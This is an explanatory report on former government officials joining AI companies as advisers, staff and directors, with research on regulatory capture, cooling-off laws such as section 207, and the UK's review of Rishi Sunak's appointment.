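# Former Government Officials as Advisers to AI Companies: Effects on Risk Assessments, Red Lines and Disclosures

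## Former officials in AI companies: who they are and what power they hold

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the US Army, would join it in a new post, "Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization". Driscoll had left the Pentagon two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, reported that he resigned after tensions with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of military modernization. During his 18 months in office, Driscoll had pushed for low-cost drones and for replacing the military's custom-built software with commercial software, which OpenAI sells.

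The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government regulates or buys from. AI companies now bring in former generals, senators, intelligence chiefs, diplomats and White House staff. These former officials may know things that engineers don't, such as how a military unit would really use a tool. They may also contribute to capture, in which a decision-maker gradually comes to serve an interested party instead of those the decision is meant to protect. In either case, the practical question is whether they change what a company judges acceptable to deploy to customers.

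Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires prominent officials to "strengthen their relationship with the government and strengthen their business". That explains why the company would want Driscoll. Driscoll's announced duties are to advise senior leaders and outside partners on AI for national and cyber security, especially among US allies, and to help OpenAI's own teams understand what security institutions need. These duties do not include a vote on what OpenAI releases or to whom.

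### Four positions and their power

Former officials at AI companies hold positions with very different amounts of power. Outside advisers can only give opinions. Salaried employees prepare decisions, and senior ones make some of them. Company directors vote on the board, to which the chief executive answers. At Anthropic, trustees help choose the directors.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-known group of outside advisers. On August 27, 2025 it launched a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a dedicated council of this kind by then, according to New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government*. The eleven founding members, with the posts given in ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Launches National Security & Public Sector Advisory Council*, were:

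- Roy Blunt, former senator for Missouri
- David Cohen, former deputy director of the CIA
- Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank
- Christopher Fonzone, former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel
- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, former administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile
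- Josh Hodges, senior director at the company VEON (no government post given)
- Jill Hruby, another former administrator of the same nuclear agency
- Mike Kuiken, visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution (no government post given)
- Dave Luber, former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA)
- Patrick Shanahan, former acting Secretary of Defense
- Jon Tester, former senator for Montana

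Several had other employers at the time. Shanahan ran Spirit AeroSystems, an aircraft-parts maker, and Blunt sat on the boards of two companies.

Anthropic asked the council to help find "high-impact applications" in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and scientific research, widen partnerships with government and support industry standards. The job of finding new uses doesn't imply authority to reject them, and no press account of the launch mentions a power to block a model or a contract. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* treats the council as Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in the national security market. But Anthropic had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon the month before, so the council did not win that agreement, though Anthropic may well have hoped its members would help with the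 next one.

Salaried employees are a mixed lot. Katrina Mulligan, formerly Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Someone in that job can matter a good deal without any formal say over deployment, because the person who deals with the customer usually shapes how the customer's request reaches everyone else. Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and on the National Security Council, works on national security policy at the same company. Anthropic's counterpart for civilian agencies is Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, as his biography on CSET's *Advisory Board* page records. (CSET is a Georgetown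 University research center that Meyer also advises.)

Other former officials work more closely with OpenAI's internal rules. McKay, in *OpenAI Expands Leadership Team with High-Profile Former Government Officials*, reported that OpenAI had made Scott Schools, a former associate deputy attorney general, its chief compliance officer. It hired Aaron Chatterji, a former chief economist at the Commerce Department, as its chief economist, a research job that has no obvious effect on what the company releases. Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, calls him the architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), Ball said he would lead a new team and work on OpenAI's policy for its most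 advanced models and on its "internal governance". Few former officials at AI companies have a job description so closely tied to how the company makes decisions. Ball also publicly criticizes both the industry and the government, so his role is unlikely to be merely symbolic.

Paul Nakasone is the leading example of a former official serving as a director. He is a retired Army general who ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command, left government in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* reported that he would also join the board's Safety and Security Committee as a "first priority". OpenAI justified the appointment by citing his cybersecurity experience. A director has a vote, which Driscoll's announced duties do not include, but it is one vote among several, and boards depend heavily on what managers choose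 to show them.

Paul Christiano, who previously worked at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has partial authority at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose safety committee oversees all of OpenAI, has appointed him to its board and to that committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's operating company.

Richard Fontaine advises Anthropic on where government could use Claude. He is also a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the board and advises the board and management. He has worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on Capitol Hill, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, a Pentagon advisory group. According to Anthropic, trustees have no financial stake in the company, which removes one reason to approve a profitable contract without scrutiny.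 Trustees influence any single deployment only indirectly, mainly by choosing directors who supervise management. Through his two roles, Fontaine helps look for government business and helps choose the directors who oversee it.

### How many officials have moved

The fullest count comes from the Revolving Door Project, an American group that campaigns against corporate influence on government. Its full list, in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), held 98 names when it went online on August 3, 2026. As of August 12, the group had found 22 former senior Biden administration officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defense contracts. Andrea Beaty, one of the list's compilers, updated it on September 16, so the August figures may be out of date.

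The compilers searched for former Biden appointees and other senior staff who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. This is a reasonable way to find names, but it is less useful for measuring scale. The list includes people at chip makers, lobbying organizations, consultancies and venture capital firms that invest in AI, so not all 98 work at companies that build models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for about half. The list also gives no count of senior Biden officials who went to banks, law firms or universities, so a reader cannot tell whether AI companies hired an unusual share of them or simply grew quickly while many people in Washington were looking for work. The compilers partly acknowledge this when they note that the Trump administration's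 cuts may have driven out some career officials who had planned to stay.

The group openly wants a future Democratic president to keep former Biden staff out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. It chose these staff because they are likely to hold power again under such a president. Its counts are still usable because they rest on named people whose jobs anyone can check, but they cover only the Biden administration.

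No one appears to have published a matching count of Republican hires. The Revolving Door Project keeps a separate list of people who shaped Trump's AI policy, such as David Sacks, who was White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026. That list covers people who made policy inside government, so its length can't be meaningfully compared with the Biden tracker's. *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (Mecklin, 2026) maps links between two congressional committees and more than 100 defense contractors, consultants and lobbyists, which is also a different population.

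At least some former officials in AI companies come from Republican administrations. Driscoll and Ball both came from the Trump administration. In January 2026 Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a former top adviser to Trump, its president and vice chairman, to work with governments and investors on AI. She joined a group of executives who oversee Meta's data center projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Hires Trump Ally Powell McCormick to Drive AI Buildout* (2026). She ranks higher at Meta than any member of Anthropic's council does at Anthropic, though her work concerns construction and finance more than model safety.

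A tracker of one federal administration also leaves out officials from state and foreign governments. Ann O'Leary, once chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom, became OpenAI's vice president of global policy in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job*, 2026). She had spent more than four years at a law firm between the two jobs, a much longer gap than Driscoll's. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that by September the company was expanding its policy team again while both parties were stepping up efforts to regulate AI across the country. OpenAI also recruited George Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer, to run "OpenAI for Countries", its program for building AI infrastructure with governments (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global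 AI Push*, 2025). His case shows that the practice extends beyond Washington, but one case cannot show how common it is elsewhere.

### The decisions an adviser might change

A risk assessment is a company's judgment of how likely and how severe the harms from a deployment are. Anthropic had to make one for Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that Anthropic says "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Selling them presumably meant deciding that a model that helps too readily is less dangerous with a vetted government user than with an anonymous member of the public. That may be right, and a former intelligence official would have something useful to say about that sort of judgment. The advisory council, as a body, had no part in the assessment because Anthropic launched Claude Gov before creating the council.

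A red line is a use that a company says it will not permit, whatever the customer offers. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military spending, noted that in 2024 OpenAI removed wording from its website that had barred military applications. OpenAI kept its bans on using its products to develop or use weapons and on spyware, communications surveillance and unauthorized monitoring of individuals. It made the change before Nakasone joined its board, so his role there does not explain it. Red lines of this kind were also at issue in the 2026 Pentagon contracts.

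Disclosure means what a company or government tells outsiders about a system, its risks and the terms of its use. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary reviews in which the US government may examine powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. In August the administration said it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it did not publish it or say when companies would start using it. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent in edits in late July, so they knew roughly what the unpublished rules would be. A former official who understands such a process could help a company tell the government more, though the public might learn nothing from it.

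### Why a company would want a former official

Researchers who study the revolving door in other industries usually consider two competing explanations. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, companies hire former officials in return for past favors or to obtain future ones. An official may go easy on a company while in office and get a job there afterward, in which case the evidence would be in decisions made before the move. Or the former official may take the job first and then try to influence old colleagues, which would show up in later contracts and rulings. Driscoll's enthusiasm for commercial software would be consistent with the first kind of bargain, but equally consistent with his believing, as Army secretary, that the Army bought software badly. Rogelberg reports no bargain, and Lee says only that the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

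The expertise hypothesis, which some studies call the "knowledge" or "schooling" hypothesis, is that companies hire former officials for what they know. Even the Revolving Door Project describes OpenAI's recruits as bringing "a fountain of knowledge", citing two people from the Commerce Department office that funds chip manufacturing. But it also argues that former defense officials could give OpenAI an advantage in winning defense contracts. The same person can bring both, since knowing how the Pentagon buys software is expertise that is also worth money to a company selling to the Pentagon. Single cases therefore rarely settle why companies hire former officials.

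A former official's party offers a rough way to tell whether a company hired them for knowledge or for connections. Knowledge of classified networks stays useful when the White House changes parties, but friendships with the people in charge lose much of their value. Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, reported that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staffers had aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI. Anthropic then came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, after months of searching. If the candidate's party was part of the appeal, Anthropic wanted standing with the new administration as well as knowledge. This is weak evidence about the other hires, though, because a government relations job is entirely about relationships.

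Companies can also buy access without employing a former official. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid another $1.54 million to outside firms, including one with ties to Trump. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying and paid outside firms $660,000. Because lobbyists are so easy to hire, access alone doesn't seem to explain well why companies gave Schools the compliance department or Ball a team that works on internal governance.

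A company may also hire an adviser for the adviser's reputation and change nothing. Responsible Statecraft came close to this view of Nakasone's appointment. OpenAI had created its safety committee after a series of departures by senior people who thought the company was neglecting safety, and the magazine saw the committee as an attempt to win back public trust. A general with a long record in cybersecurity suits that purpose whether or not anyone follows his advice. The magazine also predicted that the appointment would help make military uses of AI seem normal, and quoted the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden, who called it a "calculated betrayal" of people's rights. If Nakasone was hired only for his reputation, the appointment could promote militarization inside the company only through public opinion, not through his vote.

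These explanations all concern motives, which don't determine what effect an appointment has. A company may recruit a general for his contacts and then find that he talks it out of a reckless contract, or it may recruit an expert and ignore her. Comparisons between companies may also be distorted by a selection effect, in which the companies differ because of who they hired and when, rather than what those people did afterward. Lee described Driscoll's appointment as continuing a trend at OpenAI, which had put Nakasone on its board in June 2024 and partnered with the defense company Anduril later that year. If OpenAI accepts more military work in 2027, Driscoll may have argued for it, or OpenAI may have hired him because it had already decided to accept such work.

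## Before the move: how job prospects and cooling-off rules affect officials

An official who hopes to work for an AI company could change its risk assessment long before joining it, by objecting less. A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system has to consider what the officials who test models, buy software or write rules will tolerate, because their objections may lose it a contract or delay a release. When these officials don't object, the company's managers may conclude that the risk is acceptable.

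No one appears to have measured how job prospects or cooling-off rules affect officials who deal with AI companies. The evidence comes from studies of patent examiners, financial regulators and others who make many similar decisions that researchers can count. An Army secretary makes a few large decisions with many other people involved, so the findings apply only loosely to someone like Driscoll. They apply better to the less senior officials who test models or manage contracts.

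### Why a possible job might make officials lenient or strict

The argument for expecting leniency from officials still in office is the quid pro quo hypothesis. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) model this hypothesis mathematically in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. A firm wants to release a product that would earn it G. With probability q the product is unsafe, and releasing it would do damage D to other people. They assume that D > G > qD, so releasing a product known to be unsafe is a net loss to society, but releasing one whose safety is unknown is a net gain on average. The policymaker relies on a government expert, who finds proof of danger if the product is unsafe. The expert can sometimes hide that proof but can't invent it.

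Suppose G is 10, D is 30 and q is 0.2. The expected damage is 6, which is less than 10, so a policymaker who hears nothing from the expert allows the release. If the expert finds proof of danger and keeps quiet, the firm gains 10 and society is 20 worse off.

The firm can't legally pay for an official's silence, and the official has no guarantee that the firm will keep an informal promise of a job. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that a job can still work better than a bribe because everyone can see it. Each time the firm hires a lenient official, those still at the agency learn that leniency can lead to a job, and the firm can always claim that it wanted the person's skills. The promise becomes credible only if the firm cares enough about the future and deals with the agency repeatedly. An AI company that gives the same government testers one new model after another would meet the second condition.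 In a voluntary review, though, a tester's silence is presumably worth less to the company, because it could launch the model anyway.

Officials who want a private job may also work harder and enforce rules more aggressively to show employers how capable they are. Researchers often cite a 1995 model by the economist Yeon-Koo Che for this view. But as De Chiara and Schwarz describe the model, the prospect of a later job first encourages regulators to build expertise, then tempts them to favor the firm. Che concluded that tolerating some collusion could be worthwhile, since it may lead regulators to monitor firms more closely.

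### Evidence of leniency

The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over one million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. These firms file applications for inventors, so examiners regularly rule on the work of possible employers. Examiners also have a financial reason to move, since they earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000.

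Within each technical specialty, the patent office assigns applications roughly at random, so examiners can't choose easy cases from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. With the strictest controls, an examiner's grant rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for the future employer and 5 points higher for other firms in the employer's ZIP code.

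Perhaps these examiners had simply come to admire firms that sent in good applications. Several of the results count against that:

- The gap in favor of future employers averaged about 7 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when a job was a more realistic hope.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
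- Patents granted to future employers went on to receive 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, a sign of weaker inventions.

Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that, even without a deal, officials may avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a favor. This seems a more realistic worry than a deal in AI, too. But one person's career hopes should have less effect on a decision to buy or restrict an AI system than on a patent decision, because the AI decision usually passes through lawyers, technical staff and political appointees. Patent examiners decide largely alone, and their supervisors mostly approve what they submit.

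Researchers have found similar favoritism among credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kempf found roughly the same among analysts of riskier corporate debt. Government officials might show more favoritism, because rating agencies can lose customers if their ratings prove unreliable, and officials face no such pressure.

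*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) cites Tenekedjieva (2020), who found that state insurance commissioners who later moved to the private sector had been more lenient. It also cites Katic and Kim (2024), who found that companies received regulatory approvals faster in the period before they appointed former Department of Agriculture officials. This second finding is closer to the AI case, since a faster approval can determine when a product goes on sale. The finding could also mean that companies like to hire from agencies with which they already have good relations.

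### Evidence of strictness

Evidence on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, suggests the opposite. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied how hard these lawyers pushed their cases, for example by collecting higher damages or seeking criminal proceedings. In De Chiara and Schwarz's summary, the more aggressive lawyers were more likely to join law firms later, especially firms that specialize in SEC cases, though the link was weak. Lawyers who went on to work in Washington tended to have been laxer. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research inconclusive on whether staff departures had weakened SEC enforcement.

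Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators also seem to leave when enforcement is intense. PBS explained why this fits poorly with the quid pro quo hypothesis. If regulators won bank jobs by being lenient, fewer should move to banks when their agencies are tough. But a count of departures can't show how any one regulator treated the bank that hired them.

A study of Brazilian health purchasing may be more relevant to AI companies that sell to government. According to De Chiara and Schwarz, Barbosa and Straub (2017) found that civil servants who later joined private suppliers had bought products at lower prices than their colleagues did. Officials trying to please future employers would more likely have paid higher prices. Perhaps suppliers wanted people who understood purchasing well, which would support the expertise hypothesis.

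The largest estimates of strictness come from Duchin and Wang's study of the careers of people who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Under leaders who had gone through the revolving door, agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year, and the dollar value of those actions was 486% higher. They also issued more new rules but did not deregulate more. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between agencies and for changes over time that affected all of them.

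These numbers are less conclusive than they look. Duchin and Wang give their sample size as roughly 500 people in one place and 1,338 in another, and a few very large penalties could account for much of the dollar figure. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) defines a revolving-door regulator as someone who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after running the agency. Such people may enforce more because they already know the industry's tricks, not because they hope for another job there.

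Duchin and Wang also found that these leaders were 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity. They suggest that officials may build "bureaucratic capital", meaning knowledge and contacts that companies need when rules are hard to follow. An official who wrote a complicated AI testing standard could be strict in office and very valuable to an AI company afterward. The public would get more regulation, which would not necessarily be better.

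### How both findings can be true

Much of the disagreement may arise because researchers make different comparisons. Those who find leniency often compare how an official treats a future employer with how the same official treats everyone else. Those who find strictness usually compare officials, or whole agencies, with one another. Both findings can be true, since an official can be strict in general but lenient with one company.

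Tabakovic and Wollmann found signs of this. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than those granted by their colleagues. The departing examiners seem to have made better decisions, except when a possible employer was involved. The credit analysts Kempf studied show a similar pattern. They were more accurate overall, but in De Chiara and Schwarz's summary, those who were too optimistic about a particular deal were more likely to get a job at one of the banks selling it.

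The kind of employer probably matters too. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC benefits from hiring an aggressive prosecutor, and tough enforcement brings it more clients. An AI developer is the company under scrutiny, so it has less reason to reward toughness, unless it wants someone to run its compliance department, as OpenAI did when it hired Schools. The leniency findings therefore probably apply better to officials who deal directly with AI developers, though this judgment is based on evidence from other industries.

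In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) criticize the whole debate for treating the revolving door as a single practice. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a shorter version of their argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, recommends that restrictions vary with the agency an official leaves and the role they take. US law already does some of this, but it mainly distinguishes between ways of exerting influence.

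### What US law forbids and what it allows

The main federal law is section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. It restricts former officials mostly by limiting whom they may contact. It also includes a cooling-off period, a time after leaving office during which a former official may not do certain work or contact certain agencies. People who leave the Defense Department face additional rules. The most relevant restrictions are:

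| Rule | Who it covers | What it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207(a)(1) | All former executive-branch employees | Contacting the government about specific matters they worked on personally | Permanently |
| Section 207(a)(2) | All former executive-branch employees | Contacting the government about specific matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Section 207(c) | Senior employees | Contacting their former agency to seek action on any matter | One year |
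| Section 207(f) | Senior employees | Helping foreign governments or parties influence US officials | One year |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Officials with certain key roles in a contract above $10 million | Taking pay from the contractor | One year |
| Section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization act | Generals, admirals and their civilian equivalents | Lobbying on Defense Department matters | One or two years, by rank |

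In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) illustrate section 207(c) with a senior SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. For a year, she may not write to SEC staff on a client's behalf or be present when colleagues meet them. Deliberately breaking the law can bring up to five years in prison. During that year, she may still advise those colleagues before the meeting, help draft their letters, and discuss SEC business with Congress or other agencies.

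Section 207(c) is meant to stop former officials from influencing the government. It does not stop them from telling a company's executives which risks the Pentagon would accept, or how a testing agency reaches its conclusions. This is a very large gap, because such advice can influence what an AI company deploys. The ban should keep Driscoll from lobbying his former department for OpenAI until about September 2027, but he can advise OpenAI's own teams from his first day.

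He would need to be more careful in his work with partners in allied countries, because Section 207(f) covers advice as well as direct contact. For a year, he could not help an allied government try to change a U.S. government decision. The ban would usually not cover advising a private company abroad, or advising an ally on how to use AI in its own forces.

The defense rules close part of the gap because Section 1045 defines lobbying broadly, to include research and planning done to support a contact with officials. A retired general who prepared a company's sales team for a Pentagon meeting could therefore break the rule without attending. But the rule covers only attempts to influence the department. It would have barred Nakasone from lobbying the Pentagon for OpenAI for two years after he retired, but he could still vote as a board member on whether OpenAI should sell to the Pentagon.

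The Procurement Integrity Act goes further by banning the pay itself. An official who played one of the listed roles in awarding a large AI contract can't join the winning company as an employee, consultant or director for a year. The ban covers few people, so a general or senator who supported the purchase but held none of those roles can take the job.

Presidents have added ethics pledges for their appointees. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, Trump's 2017 pledge broadened post-employment bans while narrowing internal oversight, and Biden's 2021 pledge put more weight on disclosure and recusal (staying out of decisions that affect one's personal interests). Such pledges can change with each administration, so they offer weak protection against a bargain whose reward comes years later.

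### Officials who keep their pay below the threshold

Section 207(c), which bans officials from lobbying their former agency right after they leave, makes it possible to see who is thinking about a private job while still in government. For most employees, the ban applies only if their basic pay reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021. Employees who want to lobby their former agency can avoid the ban by earning slightly less.

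Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained nearly 22 million annual payroll records covering federal civilian employees from 2004 to 2021. For each agency, they counted employees in $1,000 salary bands. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the threshold, to estimate how many people would earn each salary if the threshold didn't exist. An unusual pile-up just below the threshold and a matching shortage just above it, a pattern economists call bunching, suggests that people are holding their pay down.

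Employees appeared to keep their pay under the salary threshold for cooling-off rules in 33 of the 166 agencies that could be tested, including the SEC and other financial regulators. About 49% of employees in those agencies appeared willing to give up pay to stay under the threshold, typically around $6,400 a year. Employees approaching the threshold received fewer promotions and smaller raises, although they had outperformed their peers. Those who had at some point earned just under it were more likely to leave government and, if they left, more likely to become lobbyists.

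The bunching of salaries below the threshold is strong evidence that many officials plan for private jobs while in office. When the team repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed bunching. SEC staff were exempt from the restriction until 2014, and their salaries began to bunch only after the exemption ended.

It is harder to show that these officials are also lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold. After 2014, those just above it, who now faced the ban, brought more enforcement actions than those just below. This is consistent with the idea that lawyers with worse private job prospects have less reason to be lenient. But the share of these lawyers below the threshold also rose from 64% to 94%. The few who remained above it may never have wanted a private job, in which case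 the ban separated them from the other lawyers without making anyone stricter.

The comparison across agencies is even weaker. Agencies with bunching had about 15% fewer paperwork regulations than the others, and their rules took up 2.1 million fewer hours a month. But one group includes the SEC and bank regulators, while the other includes the Social Security Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. These agencies do such different work that a difference in paperwork is little evidence of leniency. In an earlier draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues warned that whatever leads an agency's staff to bunch could also reduce the burden of its rules.

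The bunching evidence also doesn't cover most of the people on Anthropic's advisory council. Kalmenovitz and colleagues note that officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the government's top appointees, count as senior whatever they earn. A former Army secretary or deputy CIA director couldn't have avoided the ban by turning down a raise. The officials who can avoid it this way are lawyers, examiners and program managers, whom AI companies may hire without announcing it.

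Congressional staff respond to a similar rule in much the same way. Under a 2007 ethics law, staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary may not lobby their former colleagues for a year after leaving. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined the pay of full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016. Before the law, salaries showed no break at the 75% mark. Afterward, about 18% more staff fell just below it than just above. The pattern was stronger in the Senate, where the ban covers the whole chamber rather than only a person's former office.

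One former staff member recalled a colleague turning down a raise to avoid "this extra lobbying ban". Wirsching found that staff whose pay moved from above the ban's salary threshold to below it were about two percentage points more likely to become lobbyists right after leaving, compared with an average of 1.5% a year. Some had probably already decided to become lobbyists and arranged their pay to avoid the ban, so the lower salary did not necessarily help them get the job. Either way, the rule failed to restrain some of the people it was written for. This matters for AI because congressional staff help draft the laws that AI companies lobby on.

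### Would longer bans help?

Many proposals for reform would simply make cooling-off periods longer. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the effect with a model of an official who weighs present pay against a future job. In its simplest form, the share of salary an official will give up to avoid the ban is

λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which private job offers arrive, θ is how attractive a private job is compared with the government one, and τ is the share of private earnings lost to the ban. The discount rate r measures how much less the official values future money, and μ is wage growth. Doubling the length of the ban doubles both τ and the pay an official will give up to avoid it.

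This helps explain why the estimated benefits are so small. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) reported an early version of the results in which doubling the restriction cut leniency by 2% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.14%. The estimated cut in leniency was 2.7% in a March 2023 draft and 0.5% in the October 2023 draft, which put the drop in labor supply at 0.13%. These estimates vary too much between drafts to support a precise forecast, but all of them are small.

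The model also assumes that a one-year ban costs the official a full year of private earnings. The real cost is lower, because former officials can spend that year giving advice behind the scenes. AI companies in particular can have a former official work on internal policy or product plans until the ban ends.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a far larger effect when they doubled the expected penalty for being caught in their model. Leniency fell by about 50%, though the supply of labor also fell, by 4.1%. The size of the drop in leniency depends heavily on their assumption that the penalty rises with the square of leniency, which means that doubling the penalty roughly halves the leniency an official chooses. The direction is still plausible, because officials can avoid a ban by controlling their salary but can't avoid a supervisor who checks their decisions.

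Studies of actual bans give mixed results. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues, Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state lawmakers did not significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists. Law and Long (2012) found that restrictions on public utility commissioners lowered electricity prices for industry only temporarily, and that commissioners served shorter terms. The length of a ban may matter more for contracts, since Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* links contract gains to regulators hired within two years of leaving their agency.

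De Chiara and Schwarz propose making the ban depend on what the official did. In their model, an expert could join the firm only if they had reported evidence of danger, so the firm could not reward silence with a job. The rule would be unfair to honest experts who reported nothing because there was nothing to find. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that a company might invest too little in safety, because more evidence of danger would leave it free to hire more experts. This flaw matters for AI because the developer largely determines how safe the product is.

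### The British approach and Rishi Sunak

Britain reviews appointments individually. Former ministers must seek advice before taking a job within two years of leaving office, and the advice can include conditions suited to the role. Until October 2025, this advice came from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba), which published its letters but could not block a job or punish anyone who ignored its advice.

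Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became a senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He told Acoba that he would advise on strategy and on broad economic and geopolitical trends, but not on UK policy. The committee was concerned that the companies might appear to gain unfair access to and influence in government. It advised that he should not lobby the UK government for either company, or advise them on bids and contracts with it, for two years after leaving office. It also advised him not to use privileged information from his time as prime minister. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

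The ban on advising about government contracts goes further than section 207(c) because it covers work done inside the company. Even so, Sunak could advise Anthropic on a new model's risks, or on whether to sell it to another government, as long as he didn't use privileged information. The two-year conditions ended in July 2026. They would not have applied to George Osborne, who left the Treasury in 2016, nine years before OpenAI recruited him.

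The government abolished Acoba in the same month the committee published its advice to Sunak. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over cases involving former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those involving senior civil servants. Former ministers who seriously break the rules may now have to repay their severance money. That is a small penalty for someone moving to a well-paid job at an AI company, though it is more than Acoba could impose.

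## Why companies hire former officials and what happens to their contracts

Companies that hire someone straight out of a federal agency tend to win more contracts from that agency afterward. For an AI company, a government contract is also a deployment, so contract records show where its systems are used, which is one thing a former official might change. The records leave out contracts that a company turned down, so they wouldn't show that a retired general had talked his employer out of a reckless sale.

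The broadest evidence comes from Emery and Faccio, who studied American companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2018. They took 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms from a commercial database of careers and checked whether each had worked for any of 187 federal agencies. The database counts some consultants and advisers as holding top positions, so the study includes people without a vote. In an average year, 52% of the firms had at least one former official in a top position, and 18% had one who had arrived within two years of leaving government. Half of these recent arrivals had left government about five weeks or less before joining. The Department of Defense supplied more of them than any other agency.

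### Companies hire more when rules tighten

Emery and Faccio measured how strictly an agency regulated each industry by counting phrases in federal regulations that require or forbid something, using estimates of how far each regulation applied to that industry. After a large increase in an agency's restrictions (one standard deviation), firms hired 10.3% to 28.9% more people who had recently left that agency. The link was weakest when the comparison allowed for agency-wide changes, so part of the pattern reflects those changes rather than the agency's treatment of one industry.

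This supports the expertise hypothesis, since a company facing new rules needs someone who can explain them. Investors also seem to value such people. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' shares gained an average of 0.6% relative to their industry when the firms announced hiring a former regulator.

The pattern may also help explain why AI companies began hiring so many former officials when they did. In Emery and Faccio's data, software publishers faced an average of 276 restrictions, while makers of pesticides and fertilizers faced about 70,000. Software companies had little federal regulation to understand in those years, and AI companies now expect much more. But a company may want help either following new rules or weakening them, and a count of hires can't show which.

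### Contracts before and after a hire

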